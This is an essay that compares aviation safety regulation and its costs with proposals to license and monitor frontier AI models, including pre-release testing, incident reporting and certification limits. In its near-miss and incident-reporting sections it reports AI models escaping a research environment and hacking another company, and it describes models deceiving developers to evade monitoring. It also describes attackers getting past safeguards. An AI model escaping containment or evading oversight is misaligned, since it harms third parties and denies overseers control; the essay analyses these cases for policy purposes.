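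In 2005 Amalberti and his co-authors wrote that the safety of commercial aviation had been at a plateau of one in a million for years. Yet by Barnett's measure, a passenger's death risk fell about fivefold between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022. In *Safety tested by humans and organisations* (2023), Amalberti also reports that accidents fell from 7 per million departures in 1972 to 1 in 2017 and fewer than 1 in 2020. His figures include nonfatal accidents.

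Whether airlines have broken through the barrier depends on where it is placed and on whether one counts fatal accidents per flight or a passenger's risk of death. The 2001 article put it at one disaster per ten million events. Amalberti's later scale, in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, ended at one in a million, with the label "No system beyond this point". Airlines worldwide have one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which is safer than the later limit but not the original one. In the safest countries, however, a passenger's risk of death is about 1 in 80 million, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier at either level.

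The more modest claim, that further progress needs new kinds of remedy, is better supported. Amalberti attributes the latest gains first to work on individuals and cockpit crews, and then to closer coordination between crews, air traffic control, maintenance and ground staff, and to new technology and business models. But he also describes aviation as highly regulated and monitored. Rules kept accumulating while the risk fell, so they have not visibly undone the gains, although some may have contributed nothing.

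### The price of added rules

A rule that does no harm can still cost more than it is worth. Waycaster and colleagues reviewed 3,578 US transport regulations from 2000 to 2009 and added up the government's cost estimates for them. They could not measure how many deaths the rules had prevented, so they divided the cost by the number of deaths that still occurred. The last column below converts their results into a break-even point, using the US Department of Transportation's value of $9.1 million for each death prevented.

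| Form of transport | Average deaths a year, 2002–2009 | Cost of new rules per death that occurred | Deaths the rules must have prevented for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 45 | $69 million | 7.6 |
| Airlines | 21 | $31 million | 3.4 |
| Commuter airlines and air taxis | 42 | $11 million | 1.2 |
| General aviation | 560 | $0.5 million | 0.05 |
| Private cars and motorcycles | 41,000 | $0.15 million | 0.02 |

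Airline rules cost about 200 times as much per death as car rules. This ratio does not show that the money was wasted, because a rule that works leaves fewer deaths to divide the cost by. But to be worth their cost, the airline rules had to prevent more than three deaths for each one that occurred, and the car rules only one for every 61. The car figures omit most traffic enforcement, which state and local governments carry out.

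Repairs ordered after a crash look like better value than safety rules in general. After Flight 587, the FAA required changes to the rudder controls of 215 aircraft. Waycaster and colleagues put the total cost, including the investigation, at about $52 million. They calculate that the changes were worthwhile if the same failure would otherwise have caused at least 6 fatal accidents per billion flights, a thirtieth of the overall rate at the time. In 2000, a jackscrew in the tail of an Alaska Airlines jet failed and 88 people died. The extra inspections and lubrication that followed cost about $18.5 million and had to prevent even fewer accidents to be worthwhile. The overall accident rate is a lenient standard for a single type of failure, but both break-even rates are far below it. Toyota's recalls of 2009 and 2010 for sticking accelerators cost $1.12 billion and probably did not pay for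 themselves.

Safety rules that raise fares can also cause deaths, because some passengers will drive instead of flying. Waycaster and colleagues give 9.09 deaths per billion passenger miles for cars and 0.038 for airlines, and their figures imply that Americans flew about 550 billion miles a year. If 1 per cent of that travel had moved to the roads, about 50 more people would have died there each year, more than twice the number killed on airliners. The true figure would be lower, because long trips use motorways, which are safer than ordinary roads. In 2005 the FAA declined to require child seats for infants, who can fly free on a parent's lap, partly because it expected some families to drive rather than buy another ticket. The Conversation's *Planes, trains and automobiles* argues that cutting the risk on British railways much further would likewise raise fares and push passengers onto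 more dangerous forms of transport.

Most airline rules probably added too little to the cost of flying to make many people drive instead. The new rules cost about $640 million a year, or roughly $1.16 for each passenger on a 1,000-mile flight. A shift to driving is a greater concern when a rule requires buying an extra ticket, or when the costs of many decades of rules are combined.

Certification can also keep safer aircraft off the market. If approval costs $50 million, it adds $50,000 to the price of each aircraft when the manufacturer sells 1,000, but $500,000 when it sells 100. Owners who cannot afford a new design keep flying an old one. In the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, Congress found that the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old and that regulatory barriers were discouraging new designs. The FAA has since replaced many of its detailed requirements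 for small aeroplanes with broader performance standards. But lawsuits and weak demand had also hurt manufacturers, so the age of the fleet does not measure the harm done by certification.

### The case for spending more on airlines

The main defence of high spending is that passengers cannot protect themselves. Savage points out that private pilots choose their own aircraft, maintain them and decide how cautiously to fly, so some may reasonably accept more risk for lower costs. Airline passengers depend on decisions they cannot observe. Waycaster and colleagues suggest that people demand more protection when someone else is responsible for their safety. The high spending on buses supports this, though regulators may also be responding to the fact that bus and airline crashes can kill many people at once.

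Passengers' ignorance justifies giving them the level of safety they would choose if they were well informed. To justify more than that, one must also believe that a risk imposed by others deserves more weight than a risk people choose for themselves. Many people believe this, but a government that acts on it will save fewer lives for the same money if safety improvements elsewhere are cheaper.

Public trust is another reason for strict rules, as the industry recognised when it asked for federal regulation in the 1920s. Fear of flying, like high fares, can lead travellers to drive instead, and the risk of death per mile is about 240 times higher on the road. Rules that keep people flying may therefore save lives that airline accident figures do not include. But if Amalberti is right that each improvement makes the next accident less acceptable, regulators cannot keep adding rules until the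 public is satisfied.

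## Regulating AI like aircraft: proposals, objections and replies

Some people who want governments to regulate AI like aircraft cite aviation's safety record as proof that strict regulation works. Others want to copy the FAA's power to keep an aircraft design out of service until it passes. Some also want mandatory incident reporting, as in aviation, because it could let AI companies learn from dangerous failures before one causes a disaster. These two measures could be good ideas even if aviation's safety record proves little about regulation.

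*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), cites both aviation's safety record and the FAA's power to block aircraft. It calls the FAA's process "remarkably successful" because US commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the Washington collision, and even a perfect record would not show how much of the safety was due to the FAA.

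The plan closely follows the FAA's procedure for certifying an aircraft type. A developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements, and the developer would then run experiments to show that the model met each one. The obstacles the plan lists include writing a complete set of requirements and finding experiments that reliably test them.

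### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, uses the FAA mainly as a template and gives no accident statistics. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he is proposing rules for his own company. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Until recently he favoured only transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules.

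Under Amodei's proposal, outside evaluators would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly, though Amodei does not discuss how aviation handles such reports.

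Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

The FAA must approve an airliner's design before it can enter service. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in. The regulator could act if the developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then impose fines, ban further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent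 abuse, Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could forbid the regulator to act on its own assessment of the risk, or make it go to court first. A regulator bound by both of these optional limits would be much weaker than the FAA.

Amodei concedes that fixed rules can misdirect effort. He has seen this with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can rewrite its policy faster than a legislature can change a law. Amalberti made a similar complaint about aviation rules, although he was describing an industry that was already very safe.

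Amodei also thinks the most powerful AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, because it could threaten humanity. If it does, he would want tougher measures than he proposes now, so by his account an FAA for AI may suit only the present stage of the technology.

### Rival models and current US powers

The other leading developers want different institutions. OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, does not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and give countries and companies that follow them access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he named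 global aviation safety rules as one model, alongside financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thus uses aviation as an example of international cooperation. The article also notes the difficulty that outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, does not mention aviation. He proposes a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body would update its tests about every three months. Starting with voluntary review reduces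 the risk of locking in useless rules, but developers could ignore the tests until they became compulsory. Amodei's plan would include the power to block models from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

As of early December 2026, no US law requires frontier models to pass tests before release or lets the government block their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The government has also improvised. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to withdraw them briefly. OpenAI later agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners.

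The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, all proposed in Congress, would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a July report that the White House was considering a body modelled on FINRA. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state legislatures have passed modest laws, while the strictest bills have failed.

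### Queues, China and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, calls Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his objections. Sacks expects models to wait in long queues for approval, and he thinks the United States would lose ground to China, which would not accept the same constraints. He also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors.

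Kahn, the AI editor at *Fortune*, replies that regulated industries can stay competitive, citing San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants, which operate under food safety and labour rules. This fairly answers the claim that any regulation would badly damage the industry, but it does not address delays from waiting for approval, since a restaurant can change its menu without waiting for an inspector. If a model leads the market for six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of that time. Starting the review before the developer is ready to release would shorten the delay, if the regulator has enough staff to finish on time.

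On China, Kahn points out that Chinese rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. Those rules are weak evidence of whether China would delay a powerful model to test it for dangers. His better example is the Cold War, which the United States won while strictly regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material. But the government paid for its own weapons programme, so safety rules could not drive away customers, as they might for an AI company. Hassabis would also apply his tests to foreign models, which would protect American developers from untested competitors in the United States but not abroad.

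Amodei responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework do favour start-ups, but they help less when a company has just grown large enough to be covered, because its established rivals already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that compliance requires.

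Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee, as the FAA did with Boeing on the 737 MAX. Anthropic would therefore bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, and it suggests the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random. Neither these measures nor an exemption for small companies answers Sacks's broader objection that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise, because the government would still decide who may release the strongest models.

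### What tests before release can miss

Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that regulators are wrong to concentrate on testing AI systems before release. He points out that people give these systems arbitrary tasks in settings that no tester can list in advance, and that a regulator cannot test how a model will use a tool that nobody has invented yet. He would keep tests before release as a baseline but centre oversight on continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in use. Companies would get legal protection if they monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models, so he has a commercial interest in continuous evaluation.

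Aviation practice supports part of his argument. FAA rules require a manufacturer to show that a system performs its intended function and creates no unacceptable hazard. An autopilot has a fairly definite function, but a general-purpose model does not, so its testers have no clear way to tell when they have covered all its uses.

Stoica's comparison with people is less convincing. Societies do not imprison everyone who could commit a crime, but, as he acknowledges, they do make doctors and drivers qualify before they start. Continuous assessment also comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights, so tests before release are the last chance to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation. Amodei's plan combines these tests with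 regular risk reports and a power to reverse releases, so he and Stoica disagree mostly about emphasis.

### Short lives, heavy use and rare disasters

Airliners became safe through decades of service experience with designs that changed slowly. Developers replace frontier models within months, and a retrained model can behave differently from its predecessor in unintended ways. By the time a version has a long record, most users have moved to the next one.

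Heavy use partly makes up for this. The world's airlines take about nine months to make the 30 million accident-free flights that would show an accident rate below one in ten million, but a model that handled 100 million conversations a day would handle 30 million in just over seven hours. Developers can therefore learn about common faults, such as bad medical advice, much faster than aircraft makers can learn about theirs.

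That calculation depends on someone noticing each failure. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, but a conversation that helps someone plan an attack may look harmless, and its consequences may appear months later. The calculation also depends on future conversations resembling past ones, and they stop doing so when people find new uses for a model.

Heavy use provides the least evidence about the disasters that most worry Amodei. A billion harmless conversations are little guide to what would happen if a competent terrorist asked for help. For catastrophes, counting models makes more sense than counting conversations. Suppose 20 frontier models are each used for a year without causing a catastrophe. If they all carry the same independent risk, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that each model's yearly risk is below about 14 per cent. Even a much lower risk would be unacceptable,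 and waiting for a better estimate means running the risk in the meantime.

The alternative is to learn from near misses. In July 2026, according to Kahn, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, tightened the test environments and began to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. The aviation industry responds to nonfatal incidents in roughly the same way. But an aircraft design cannot hurt the public until somebody builds and flies it, whereas these models did damage during research. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them, which is an argument for the earlier checks in *Certified Safe*.

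### Incident reporting for AI

Anthropic's proposal would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the government. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. *The Frontier Act* (2026), the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, has a similar list but counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. The bill's sponsor has since revised the text. The broader wording is closer to aviation practice because it includes near misses, which offer lessons before anyone is hurt.

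Neither definition would produce anything like NASA's reporting system, which is separate from enforcement and shares its lessons with the whole industry. Under Anthropic's framework, reports would go to the agency that enforces the rules, and the agency would share them with other government bodies and national laboratories. The framework does not require the agency to warn other developers, and a similar gap preceded the TWA crash of 1974. Stoica's proposed legal protection for companies that disclose incidents would copy more of what makes aviation reporting work.

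### Known physics and learned systems

Engineers understand why metal cracks and how air flows over a wing much better than they understand why a trained model produces a particular answer. The FAA also faces this problem, because manufacturers want to use machine learning in aircraft.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains where the usual methods fail for AI. Engineers normally start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and part, and check that every piece of the design serves a requirement. They can't do this for a trained neural network, which may have thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a requirement. Frontier models have vastly more. Engineers also struggle to analyse a neural network's failures, because they may be unable to identify the ways it could go wrong.

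The FAA is moving slowly on AI in aircraft. It distinguishes fixed systems, which stop learning before they enter service, from those that continue to learn in flight. Fixed systems can be certified, but every updated version needs a new safety assessment, which limits how often a manufacturer can change them. The FAA treats systems that keep learning as a research topic. It wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first, and in 2024 it thought that agreed methods for the most safety-critical fixed systems might be possible in three to five years. European regulators are also moving in stages. They issued guidance for the simplest level of machine learning in 2021 and plan guidance for fully autonomous systems in 2028, according to *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025).

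Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, found that the FAA already has the legal powers to regulate AI in aircraft and air traffic control. But its software rules call for repeatable results and complete traceability, and do not cover the quality of training data. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also doubted that the agency employed enough AI experts. They preferred that existing agencies oversee AI in their own sectors, partly because a new agency would take years to staff, though they accepted that some chatbots might fall under no existing regulator.

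By 2024, the agency that Amodei takes as a model had not worked out how to certify a neural network for a safety-critical job. A regulator of frontier models could set itself an easier task. If a test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the government has grounds to block it without calculating a failure rate. But passing the test doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the testers may have failed to draw out the capability.

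If Downer is right that design stability matters more than calculation, the lack of a good theory is less serious than it seems. AI developers could in principle change their models in small steps too, but competition pushes them to take larger ones. Aircraft engineers can also use physics to judge which steps are small. They can often work out which parts of an aircraft a new engine will affect, although Boeing and the FAA misjudged the changes to the 737 MAX. AI developers have no comparable way to predict which of a model's behaviours will change when they slightly alter its training.

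### Deliberate misuse

To certify an aircraft, regulators assess whether it works as intended and what happens when something breaks. With a few exceptions, such as requiring reinforced cockpit doors, they do not assess what a malicious person could do with a working aircraft. The airliners that hijackers flew into buildings in September 2001 had no mechanical fault. Governments rely mainly on passenger screening, intelligence and policing to prevent such attacks.

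Two of the dangers on Amodei's list, cyberattacks and biological weapons, come largely from people who misuse a model that works well. Failure rates are a poor guide to this risk. Engineers can estimate how often a part will wear out, but an attacker can try thousands of requests until one gets past a model's safeguards, then reuse and share it. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that researchers were publishing many new attacks of this kind every month. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, so Anthropic would also require developers to protect the weights and test their own defences regularly.

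Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Airport security is a closer comparison for these risks than aircraft certification, because authorities change their screening as attackers change their methods, and they control who may board as well as checking the aircraft. A regulator that followed this example would update its tests often, as Hassabis proposes, and would set rules on which customers may use a model's most dangerous capabilities.
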